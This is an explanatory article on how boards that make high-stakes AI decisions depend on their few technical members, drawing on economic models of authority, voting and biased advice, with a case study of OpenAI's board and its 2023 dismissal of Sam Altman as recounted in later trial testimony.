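# Expertise asymmetry on bodies that make high-stakes AI decisions

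## How a decision-making body depends on its technical members

A board, committee or panel has expertise asymmetry when a few members can assess the evidence for themselves and the others cannot. This is often the case on bodies that make decisions about AI systems. A company's directors may have to decide whether a new model is safe to release, or a regulator's advisers may have to decide whether an AI device should be used in hospitals. Their evidence consists of test results, error rates and reports from people who tried to break the system's safeguards. Perhaps one or two members could find a flaw in this evidence. The rest have to rely on someone else's assessment when they vote.

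Drug regulators, central banks and company audit committees have dealt with expertise asymmetry for decades, and economists and philosophers have worked out a fair amount about what a group gains from its experts and how relying on them goes wrong.

A technical member here means one who can assess the technical evidence on a question without relying on someone else's summary. A lay member is one who cannot, even if she is an expert in another field. The same person can be either, depending on the question. A machine-learning researcher is a technical member when the board discusses whether a test measured the right thing, but a lay member when it discusses whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. Deference means adopting the technical member's conclusion without judging it independently. A lay member who follows the argument, checks the steps she can and is persuaded by it has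 not deferred.

### Three gaps that look alike

When critics complain that a board "lacked expertise", they may have any of three shortages in mind, and the cures differ.

Board members can differ in technical knowledge, inside information, and experience of running a board. Technical knowledge lets a member read an evaluation of a model and see what it leaves out. Inside information means knowing what the tests found, which engineers objected, and what management dropped from the briefing. A computer science professor who joins from outside may have plenty of technical knowledge but no inside information, while the company's finance chief may have the reverse. Experience of running a board means knowing how to demand documents, when to hire a lawyer who does not also work for management, and how to remove an executive without losing the staff. OpenAI's board included the company's chief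 scientist when it dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, so a lack of members who understood the technology can hardly explain everything that happened there.

A board can fix a shortage of technical knowledge by recruiting. Recruiting does little to get it inside information, which depends on rights of access and on staff who are willing to talk. Technical knowledge does help here, because members need some of it to know which documents to ask for. But even a board made up entirely of scientists can suffer from single-source dependence, where everything a body knows on a matter comes through one person or one chain of people. This happens, for example, when all the scientists rely on the same management summary.

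### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), gives the standard account of why someone can have the right to decide without controlling the decision. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever holds the information.

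Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who investigates possible projects and proposes one. A board and its management are one of their examples. Each side can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth, and the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal learns the facts, she picks her favourite project and does not need the agent. Otherwise, the projects all look alike to her, and because at least one would be very bad for her, she approves whatever the agent proposes rather than pick blindly. How much she loses by doing so depends on their congruence, α, which in the simplest version is the probability that both prefer the same project.

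Suppose, for illustration, that the board learns the facts for itself 20% of the time, the agent learns them 80% of the time, and α is 0.7. The board then makes its own choice in 20% of cases, approves the agent's proposal in 64%, and does nothing in the remaining 16%, where neither knows the facts. It has formal authority in every case but real authority in only 20% of them, and it gets its preferred project about 65% of the time. If the board takes on too much other business and its chance of learning the facts drops to 5%, it gets its preferred project about 58% of the time.

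An agent who expects the board to interfere less has more reason to do the work, and much of the paper is about this compensating effect. In the same example, if the agent's chance of learning the facts rose from 80% to 90% in response, the busy board would be as well off as before. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed organisation keeps its superiors somewhat overloaded, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable.

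It is doubtful that a safety board should take comfort from this. According to a footnote in the paper, the uninformed principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposal because, in the basic model, a project she likes less is still no worse for her than no project. That assumption is reasonable for product lines, but a dangerous release is worse than no release. The footnote also considers a case in which one of the candidate projects is harmful. There the uninformed principal keeps some power, because she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her verifiable evidence that rules the harmful project out. So a lay board that cannot judge which option is best may still be able to insist on proof that the proposed option is not the disastrous one. That proof has to be "hard" information in the paper's sense, which the other party can check once it is presented, rather than "soft" information,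 which cannot be checked and amounts to a suggestion.

Several conditions shift real authority towards the agent, including urgency and a larger number of principals. The less time there is before a decision loses its value, the less thoroughly the principal investigates. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the papers before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. When several principals share the benefit of checking, each has a reason to leave it to the others, and under ordinary assumptions about how burdensome effort is, a larger group can end up knowing less than a single owner would. A board of seven lay members fits this description if each assumes that another has read the appendix.

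Giving a board more formal power can also reduce the information it gets from management. Managers whose aims differ considerably from the board's may withhold what they know, because a well-informed board can overrule them. When their aims are closely aligned with the board's, giving it more power can lead them to share more.

### What one expert is worth in a vote

Aghion and Tirole's principal has a single mind. Real boards vote, and the vote can waste what the technical member knows.

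In a simple model, a board of seven votes on a yes-or-no question. One member is an expert who is right 90% of the time, and the other six are lay members who are each right 60% of the time. The model assumes that all seven judge independently, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that the two kinds of error are equally bad. A simple majority is then right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a board of seven lay members and 90% for the expert alone. The majority outvotes a correct expert in about 16% of all decisions and overrules a mistaken one in about 5%.

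The best possible rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 for the expert and 1.5 to 1 for each lay member. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so six lay votes together carry odds of 1.5^6, or about 11.4 to 1, slightly more than the expert's 9 to 1. The lay members can overrule the expert only if all six vote against her. This rule gives the right answer 90.1% of the time.

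The improvement over following the expert's recommendation is a tenth of a percentage point. With these numbers, the lay members add almost nothing to accuracy, and even when all six disagree with the expert, they are right only 56% of the time.

But the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. When lay members are right 60% of the time, following the expert beats a majority vote only if her accuracy exceeds about 75%. If they were right 70% of the time, a plain majority of the seven would be right 91.1% of the time, slightly more often than the expert, and the weighted vote would reach 93.2%. Nobody on a real board knows these percentages, so a board that defers is assuming that its expert's accuracy on the question at hand is well above 75% and that its lay members are not much better than chance.

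The result also depends heavily on the assumption that both errors are equally bad, which is the least plausible of the assumptions for high-stakes decisions. Suppose that wrongly approving a system would be 20 times as bad as wrongly holding it back. The board should then approve only when the odds that approval is right exceed 20 to 1. The expert's support alone gives odds of 9 to 1, which is not enough. If the lay members also favor approval by four votes to two, the odds rise to 9 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 20.25 to 1, which is just enough. So the lay members matter more when one error is much worse than the other, provided they have formed their own views.

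### Copied votes and second experts

Members' votes can easily fail to be independent. If six lay members always vote with the one expert, who is right 90% of the time, every vote is seven to nil and is also right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If seven people of her ability had agreed independently, the odds that they were right would be nearly 4.8 million to 1, but the vote would look the same to an outsider.

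The philosopher Alvin Goldman shows in *Experts* (2001) that when a newcomer knows one expert believes a claim, learning that a second person believes it too adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the expert when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower agrees either way, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the expert only 40% of the time, if they do so just as often when she is wrong as when she is right.

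Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A copied vote on a board might still contribute something, for example if a lay member chose which expert to follow from several candidates and had some skill at choosing. That contribution is small, and it disappears if the board only ever had one expert to follow.

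Members can also copy one another without meaning to defer. Herding is voting against one's own assessment because of how others have voted. Sequential voting, in which members vote one after another in view of the rest, makes herding possible. Simultaneous voting, in which all members vote at once and then reveal their votes, prevents it, but does not address opinions that members copied from each other before the vote.

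Adding a second expert improves the board's accuracy more than any change to the voting rule. If one lay member is replaced by another expert who is also right 90% of the time and judges independently, the two experts agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time. In the other 18% of cases their opinions cancel out, and the board learns that the question is open, which it could not have learned from one expert. If the board follows the majority of the five lay members in those cases, its overall accuracy is 93.3%.

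This check depends on the experts being independent, and two experts in the same field often aren't. They trained in the same places, they trust the same methods, and on a company board they may both be reading the same test report. Suppose each is right 90% of the time, but half the time they rely on a common source and so are right or wrong together. They then agree more often than independent experts would, 91% of the time, but the risk that an agreed answer is wrong rises from 1.2% to 6%. If they always rely on the same source, they always agree and are still right only 90% of the time, so the second expert adds reassurance but no information. More agreement can therefore come with less information, which is a problem for a lay member who can judge the answer only by whether the experts agree.

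### An adviser with a bias

So far the expert has been honest but sometimes mistaken. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, instead studied an adviser who knows the answer perfectly but wants a slightly different outcome than the decision-maker does.

In the version economists use most, the right answer is a number between 0 and 1, such as the right length of delay before a release as a fraction of a year, and every value is equally likely. The body wants to choose that number, while the adviser wants it to choose the number plus b, where b is the adviser's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and what it wants. Economists call the adviser's message cheap talk because sending it adds nothing to the adviser's loss and nobody can check it.

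With b at 0.05, the adviser would like about two and a half weeks more delay than the body would. If the body took every figure at face value, the adviser would add the two and a half weeks. The body, knowing this, would subtract them, and the adviser would then have reason to add more. Exact figures are therefore not credible, but with this bias the adviser can credibly send three rough messages: "short" for anything below 0.133, "medium" for 0.133 to 0.467, and "long" for anything above. The body responds with the midpoint of the range, so 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. An adviser who knows that the truth is exactly 0.133 would like the body to choose 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3, so he is indifferent between "short" and "medium". He prefers "short" if the truth is below 0.133 and "medium" if it is just above.

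Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2, so the adviser's recommendations are most precise at the end of the scale opposite his bias. If he favors delay, the body learns much more when he recommends hardly any than when he recommends a long one.

The lengths must add up to 1 and the shortest must be more than zero, so N distinguishable messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1, where b is the adviser's bias. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, list the resulting thresholds. The adviser loses the fourth message when b reaches 1/24, the third at 1/12 and the second at 1/4. The one message he has left then conveys nothing, because he would send it whatever he knew.

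In this model, the body's average squared error is 0.083 with no advice and 0.016 with the three messages available at a bias of 0.05. If the body let the adviser decide outright, the adviser would overshoot by 0.05 every time and the error would be 0.0025. By its own standards, then, the body does worse by keeping the decision and listening to the adviser than by handing the decision over. This remains true even at a bias of 0.25, where the advice is worthless. The model doesn't show that lay boards should give up their decisions, because it assumes that the adviser has perfect knowledge and a small, constant, known bias. But it does quantify the loss from keeping formal authority over someone who knows more.

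The bias can also vary with circumstances. In Jain and Roy's leading example, headquarters must choose the capacity of a new product line and relies on a regional manager who likes expansion, especially when demand looks strong. Good news about demand makes her account of local conditions less believable, even though the two are unrelated. In their main worked case, publishing the demand study in full would let her credibly draw five distinctions about local conditions after weak news and none after strong news. By the same logic, if commercial promise widens the gap between what an AI company's executives want and what its board wants, the executives' accounts of safety tests would be least informative when the market for the model looks best, though this is an extrapolation from the example.

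In laboratory experiments, people acting as advisers do pass on less as interests diverge, but they often reveal more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight large language models in the adviser's role and found even stronger over-disclosure. On a scale where 1 is full disclosure, the models scored between 0.82 and 0.96, excluding one that kept breaking the required format, while the theory predicts 0.18 to 0.53. They stated the true number plus their bias rather than giving only a rough category. Anyone who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained them nothing. Instructions to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many categories the theory allows, the four reasoning models named a correct category in 20% to 99% of messages, so they were able to play the strategic game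 but mostly did not do so unprompted.

The Crawford–Sobel limit therefore seems to show what a body can count on from a calculating adviser better than it predicts what a typical adviser will do. This is limited comfort to a lay member, who could correct for an adviser's bias if its size were known but usually has to guess.

A second adviser helps in some cases. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, consider a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they lean the same way but always helps if they lean in opposite directions, in which case a debate with room for rebuttal may bring out the whole truth. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, by contrast, is about a principal who cannot do a task herself and must hand it to one of two biased, imperfectly informed experts. A second expert can then help even when he is as biased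 as the first or more so, and the principal does better with equal biases than with opposite ones. So a board that wants opinions on a release would look for members who lean in opposite directions, while a board hiring an outside firm to run the tests might be content to choose between two firms with the same bias.

A cruder method relies on an action that both advisers dislike whatever the facts are. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that the decision-maker can get the truth from both by taking that action whenever their stories differ, though he adds that assuming such an action exists is not necessarily realistic. An indefinite halt would be a threat to two executives who both want to ship a product, but not to an adviser who wants a halt anyway.

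### How a lay member can judge an expert

All these calculations assume that the lay members know who the expert is and how good she is. Goldman asks how a novice who lacks the time or ability to become an expert can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other, and he considers five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

Much of what experts assert is esoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that a novice cannot judge whether it is true or how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The novice can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. This evidence is unreliable because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses seem quick and confident whatever they know. It is even less reliable where experts are paid well for a confident manner,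 as professional expert witnesses are.

A novice can also ask how many other experts agree. But a large school whose members all take their opinions from one leader should count as only one opinion. To weigh the experts' agreement properly, the novice would need to know how independent they are of each other, which is usually as hard for an outsider to judge as the original question.

Credentials and appraisals by other experts are third on Goldman's list. He treats them as indirect signs of agreement, because those who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered the methods and beliefs they themselves hold. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that grants it. Goldman cites a critique of the mental health professions, in which credentials are common but the critic found the actual expertise highly doubtful. The same worry applies to the study of dangerous abilities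 in AI models because the field is young.

An outsider can more easily discover experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Part of the gap could come from companies' choice of what to study and publish. Comparing two experts' interests stops working as a test when both have a stake, or when a whole field shares one. Researchers who compete for money and recognition may all overstate the strength of their results to outsiders, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

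Goldman thinks that past track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can check today can become one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could have told whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees somebody get such things right repeatedly can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one. But often the record does not exist or the novice cannot get access to it. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right.

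A record of ten predictions that a board can check is long enough to help it judge an expert. An expert who is right 90% of the time would get at least nine of the ten right about 74% of the time, while one who is right 60% of the time would do so about 5% of the time. But a board that rules on two or three major releases a year would need several years to collect ten predictions, and the ones that matter most to it, about rare disasters, may never be tested. If an expert warns of a 2% chance of catastrophe and nothing happens, the board learns almost nothing about the expert's accuracy.

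*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* takes a harsher view and recommends giving up on the problem, arguing that assessing the people who testify will not reliably move a doubtful novice to a better-justified judgement. That may well be right for somebody watching two rival scientists on television, but boards have powers that Goldman's novice lacks. They can make the experts answer each other in writing, commission an independent test, require disclosure of interests and keep a log of predictions. Each improves one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, and none requires the lay members to become experts.

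### Four ways the dependence fails

Lay members defer too much when they stop forming their own views. With the original numbers, this barely reduces the board's accuracy, which makes the habit easy to fall into. It does more harm when a question falls outside the expert's field and members still follow her. If she and every other member are each right 60% of the time on such questions, a board that copies her is also right 60% of the time, while a majority vote of seven independent members would be right 71% of the time. Deference also removes the only check on the expert's mistakes, and it produces unanimous votes that outsiders will mistake for seven separate opinions.

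The opposite mistake is to ignore the expert, and with the same numbers it loses much more accuracy, because the group is right 79.3% of the time instead of 90%. Six people who each feel moderately sure can outvote one who knows, all in good faith. Sometimes the expert's knowledge never reaches the discussion. Experiments have found that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knew rather than unshared information, meaning relevant facts that only one or a few members know.

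A biased expert gives the body either rough categories, as in the cheap-talk model, or confident figures that are skewed in one direction by an unknown amount. Recusal, in which a member stands aside from a matter because of a conflict of interest, is the obvious remedy, but applying it strictly can leave a body without its only technical member. This is a particular risk in a small field, where the people who understand a system best have often built it, invested in it, or worked for its maker or a competitor.

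A body can also lose its expert when she resigns, her term ends, or whoever appoints the members replaces her. If a lay member takes her seat and all seven judge for themselves, accuracy falls from 90% to 71%. A board that has spent years copying her may do even worse, because its members are out of practice. It will also find it harder to choose a successor, because she was the member most able to tell a good candidate from a plausible one. Depending on a single expert makes this failure abrupt, because she may have been the only member who kept the files, had contacts among the staff, and remembered which assurances turned out to be false.

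## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

The directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suffered this kind of loss in November 2023. On Friday the 17th they announced that they had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had collected much of the evidence against Altman and voted for the dismissal, but by Monday he had signed a petition to reinstate Altman. By late Tuesday Altman had his job back, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him would stay on the board.

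Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Sutskever testified under oath in a deposition on 1 October 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard from him, Altman and several former directors and executives in April and May 2026. These witnesses had reputations to protect, and some had money at stake.

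### Who sat on the board

In 2023 the highest authority at OpenAI was the board of a nonprofit whose declared purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most work) benefits all of humanity. Three of the board's six members worked for the company: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The other three were independent, and OpenAI (2023) said when it announced the dismissal that they held no equity. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

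Sutskever could judge almost any evidence about OpenAI's models for himself, and Brockman, an engineer, could judge much of it. It is less clear how much the independent directors could judge. None of them did machine-learning research, though D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer and Toner studied AI policy for a living. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the methods of OpenAI's internal safety reviewers had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director who knows that much can ask good questions about a safety test, even if she couldn't run one.

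But Sutskever rarely spoke to Toner or McCauley in 2023. When OpenAI's lawyer asked how well the two knew the company's operations, he said they seemed to have "some familiarity" but that he found it hard to assess. He had once supported asking Toner to leave the board because of an article of hers that he remembered as praising Anthropic, a competitor.

The three independent directors made up only half the board, so they could not outvote Altman without the vote of someone who worked for him. Sutskever, the board's strongest technical member, cast that deciding vote and was also the board's chief witness. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left.

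### The memo and its sources

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner traced the decision to the moment when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. Sutskever said he discussed Altman with the three independent directors, and then one of them, most likely D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling them.

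Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that, on its first page, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. Most or possibly all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

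OpenAI's lawyer asked him where the memo's claims came from. For each of the three claims below, he could have asked someone else.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it | Did he ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported a colleague's view on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | Jason Kwon, the colleague | No |
| Altman had lost an earlier job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour | Murati, who had it from Brad Lightcap, another executive | Lightcap | No |
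| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticised him | Murati | Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between them | No |

Sutskever said it "didn't occur" to him to speak to these people and that he had "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". The Y Combinator claim passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever to the directors. If, for illustration, each retelling keeps a story accurate 90% of the time, the story will still be accurate after three retellings about 73% of the time.

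Some of the memo was firsthand. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he had heard directly what Altman told him. He had also suggested in the memo that the directors talk to particular people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether they had and didn't recall discussing it with the directors. The directors did speak to Murati themselves, which gave them a chance to question the original source. But a complaint they heard from her and then read in Sutskever's memo still came from one person.

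The lawyer who drew out these admissions represented OpenAI and had a strong incentive to make the memo look careless. Sutskever still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He may therefore have played down the memo in his testimony. But Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon could all have contradicted him if he had in fact interviewed them, so his account of what he failed to check is probably reliable.

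### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of its GPT-4 language model, eleven days before the board announced the dismissal. The company had an internal Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review new models before release. One section of Sutskever's memo was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason Kwon had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

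The accusation concerned only what Altman had told Murati about Kwon's opinion. It was not a claim that the model was dangerous, and on its own it did not establish that the model had skipped its review, though it might sound broader to a worried director.

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist as well as a director, but he knew very little about the episode. He had not spoken to Kwon. He was able to understand a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a flagship product, but he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. When the lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever replied that "back then, I thought I knew it", but that he had known it only at second hand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

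Murati testified at the trial that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). This is almost certainly the episode described in the memo. She also testified that she had checked with Kwon, found that his version differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the safety board. Sutskever had not done that checking. Her evidence supports the memo's accusation but undercuts the more alarming reading, that OpenAI released an unreviewed model to the public.

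Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, nevertheless advanced that reading at the trial. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that none was required, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Molo was alleging that the company broke its own safety rules, whereas in Murati's version an executive caught a false statement in time. Directors who relied on the memo had no good way to tell which had happened, though talking to Kwon and checking the safety board's records would probably have settled it.

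Neither step requires knowledge of machine learning. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side on how nonprofits are run, said that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described even if the model turned out to be safe. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer answered that he did not need to know about it to judge a board's responsibilities. He charged $1,500 an hour, had earned at least $300,000 from the case, and was giving his opinion on facts Molo asked him to assume, which went further than Murati's account. He still seems right on the narrow point, because judging whether a chief executive told the truth about a lawyer's advice takes no technical knowledge.

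### What the directors knew without the memo

The directors had other reasons to distrust Altman, some from their own experience. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 through social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She saw screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her, because she was used to it. She had given the same account on a podcast two years earlier, when she also accused Altman of withholding information and in some cases "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024).

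Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, gave similar evidence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence in his lawsuit. Toner had no such tie to Musk and had given her account publicly long before the trial.

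Some of the directors' other discoveries had more to do with safety. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey described several in a book on OpenAI, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises them. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund.

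McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's supervision.

The board therefore depended partly on a single source, Murati. It relied on her most for how Altman treated his executives, since nearly everything in the memo on that subject came through her. The directors had first-hand evidence of whether he was honest with the board, and this was the issue they cited publicly, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples, although it could have cited the launch of ChatGPT and the two missing approvals without exposing Murati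 or Sutskever.

### How the board lost its position

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). As interim chief executive, Murati had to explain to the staff a decision that was based partly on her own complaints.

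Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and failed to see that she could do that herself. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal.

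Murati's text messages from that weekend do not entirely fit her own account. She told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, so they had given her some explanation, good or not. She told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name to something, apparently a new board statement defending its decision. She also told Altman that she hoped Nadella could help reverse the decision.

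The directors replaced Murati on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire all of them. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed. On Monday morning, Murati told a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning.

Sutskever later explained that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. He had misjudged the staff, and testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would go against its mission. Toner replied, as he remembered it, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances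 in which that was true, but that these were not extreme enough.

After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still had formal authority, with three of the four votes and the legal right to stand by their decision. But within a weekend they had lost real authority, because nobody inside the company would vouch for the decision. The author of the memo now wanted Altman back, and the source of the screenshots was helping to organise his return.

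At the trial, however, Sutskever confirmed what he had written, and Murati stood by her criticisms, which she called "completely management related". Murati had not wanted the dismissal, and Sutskever changed his mind about its consequences. A board that relies on insiders for evidence can therefore lose their support even if none of the evidence turns out to be false, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a case where the evidence was wrong.

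### OpenAI's account, the outside review and the verdict

Altman denied that he was dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. When Molo suggested that business associates had called him a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He said he was completely shocked by the call in which the directors dismissed him. Lopatto reported that Altman said he told them a blog post would throw the company into chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it", and that they replied it was too late to stop. The events of the next four days support his criticism of how the directors carried out the dismissal.

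OpenAI made its fullest case in March 2024, when it published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to the summary, the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale found that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

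Some of the findings favour the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement had accurately described the directors' reasons, and Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). But OpenAI never published the full report. The committee that commissioned it consisted of Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, both of whom had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Readers have to rely on the new board's summary of the findings, much as directors rely on summaries from management.

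The finding about safety is more believable than its origin might suggest, because Toner had said something similar. According to Tech Monitor, she wrote when she resigned that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. The finding still leaves room for a broader concern about safety. Although the directors did not think that a particular product was unsafe, several of their complaints were about whether they could believe what Altman told them about safety approvals. A board that cannot rely on such reports has a safety problem even if none of the company's products has caused harm so far.

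Musk had accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and its founders of unjustly enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had brought both claims too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The statute of limitations was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits, as Fortune (2026) noted. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict is a legal victory for OpenAI, but it neither clears Altman of the former directors' accusations nor confirms them.

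### Ignorance, dependence or inexperience

A better grasp of machine learning would probably not have changed any decision in this episode. The directors needed to know whether Altman had misquoted Kwon, whether a committee had approved three enhancements or one, and who owned a fund. Toner found the gap in the approvals without Sutskever's memo. Technical knowledge would have mattered if the board had needed to judge how dangerous the unapproved enhancements were, but it did not dismiss Altman on that ground. Sutskever, an expert on neural networks, had the most technical knowledge of the directors, but he was new to investigating an executive and made the same mistakes as the rest.

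Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He was one of the four directors who rushed it, so he was excusing a mistake as well as admitting it, but his explanation does fit WilmerHale's list of what the directors left out. More experienced directors would probably have hired an outside lawyer to interview the people named in the memo, which would have made them less dependent on Murati's account. They would probably also have settled before the vote who would defend the decision to the staff, which would have exposed Murati's reluctance while they could still change course.

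The directors had one serious reason to hurry. If Sutskever was right that Altman would make the discussions disappear, every interview was a risk, because Kwon and Lightcap worked for Altman and either might have told him. But secrecy was a reason to choose the interviews carefully, and it doesn't explain why Sutskever never thought of them. The directors could also have drawn up a short list of incidents in secret, using their own emails and minutes as proof.

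Even a well-documented case for dismissing Altman might have failed, because Microsoft's offer let employees threaten to leave at little risk to themselves, and the directors had no comparable threat. That imbalance probably explains Altman's return at least as well as any weakness in the evidence. The board's dependence on two insiders sped up the collapse, because once they defected, no one else could tell the staff from their own experience why the board had acted. A fuller inquiry might have won over some of the senior staff, or persuaded the directors to stop short of dismissal.

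OpenAI's changes mainly addressed the board's inexperience and its access to information. In March 2024 the company added three directors who had led or advised large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline so that staff could report problems without going through an executive or a friendly director. But Sutskever had left the board, and none of the new directors was an AI researcher. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In May 2024 the company created a separate safety committee.

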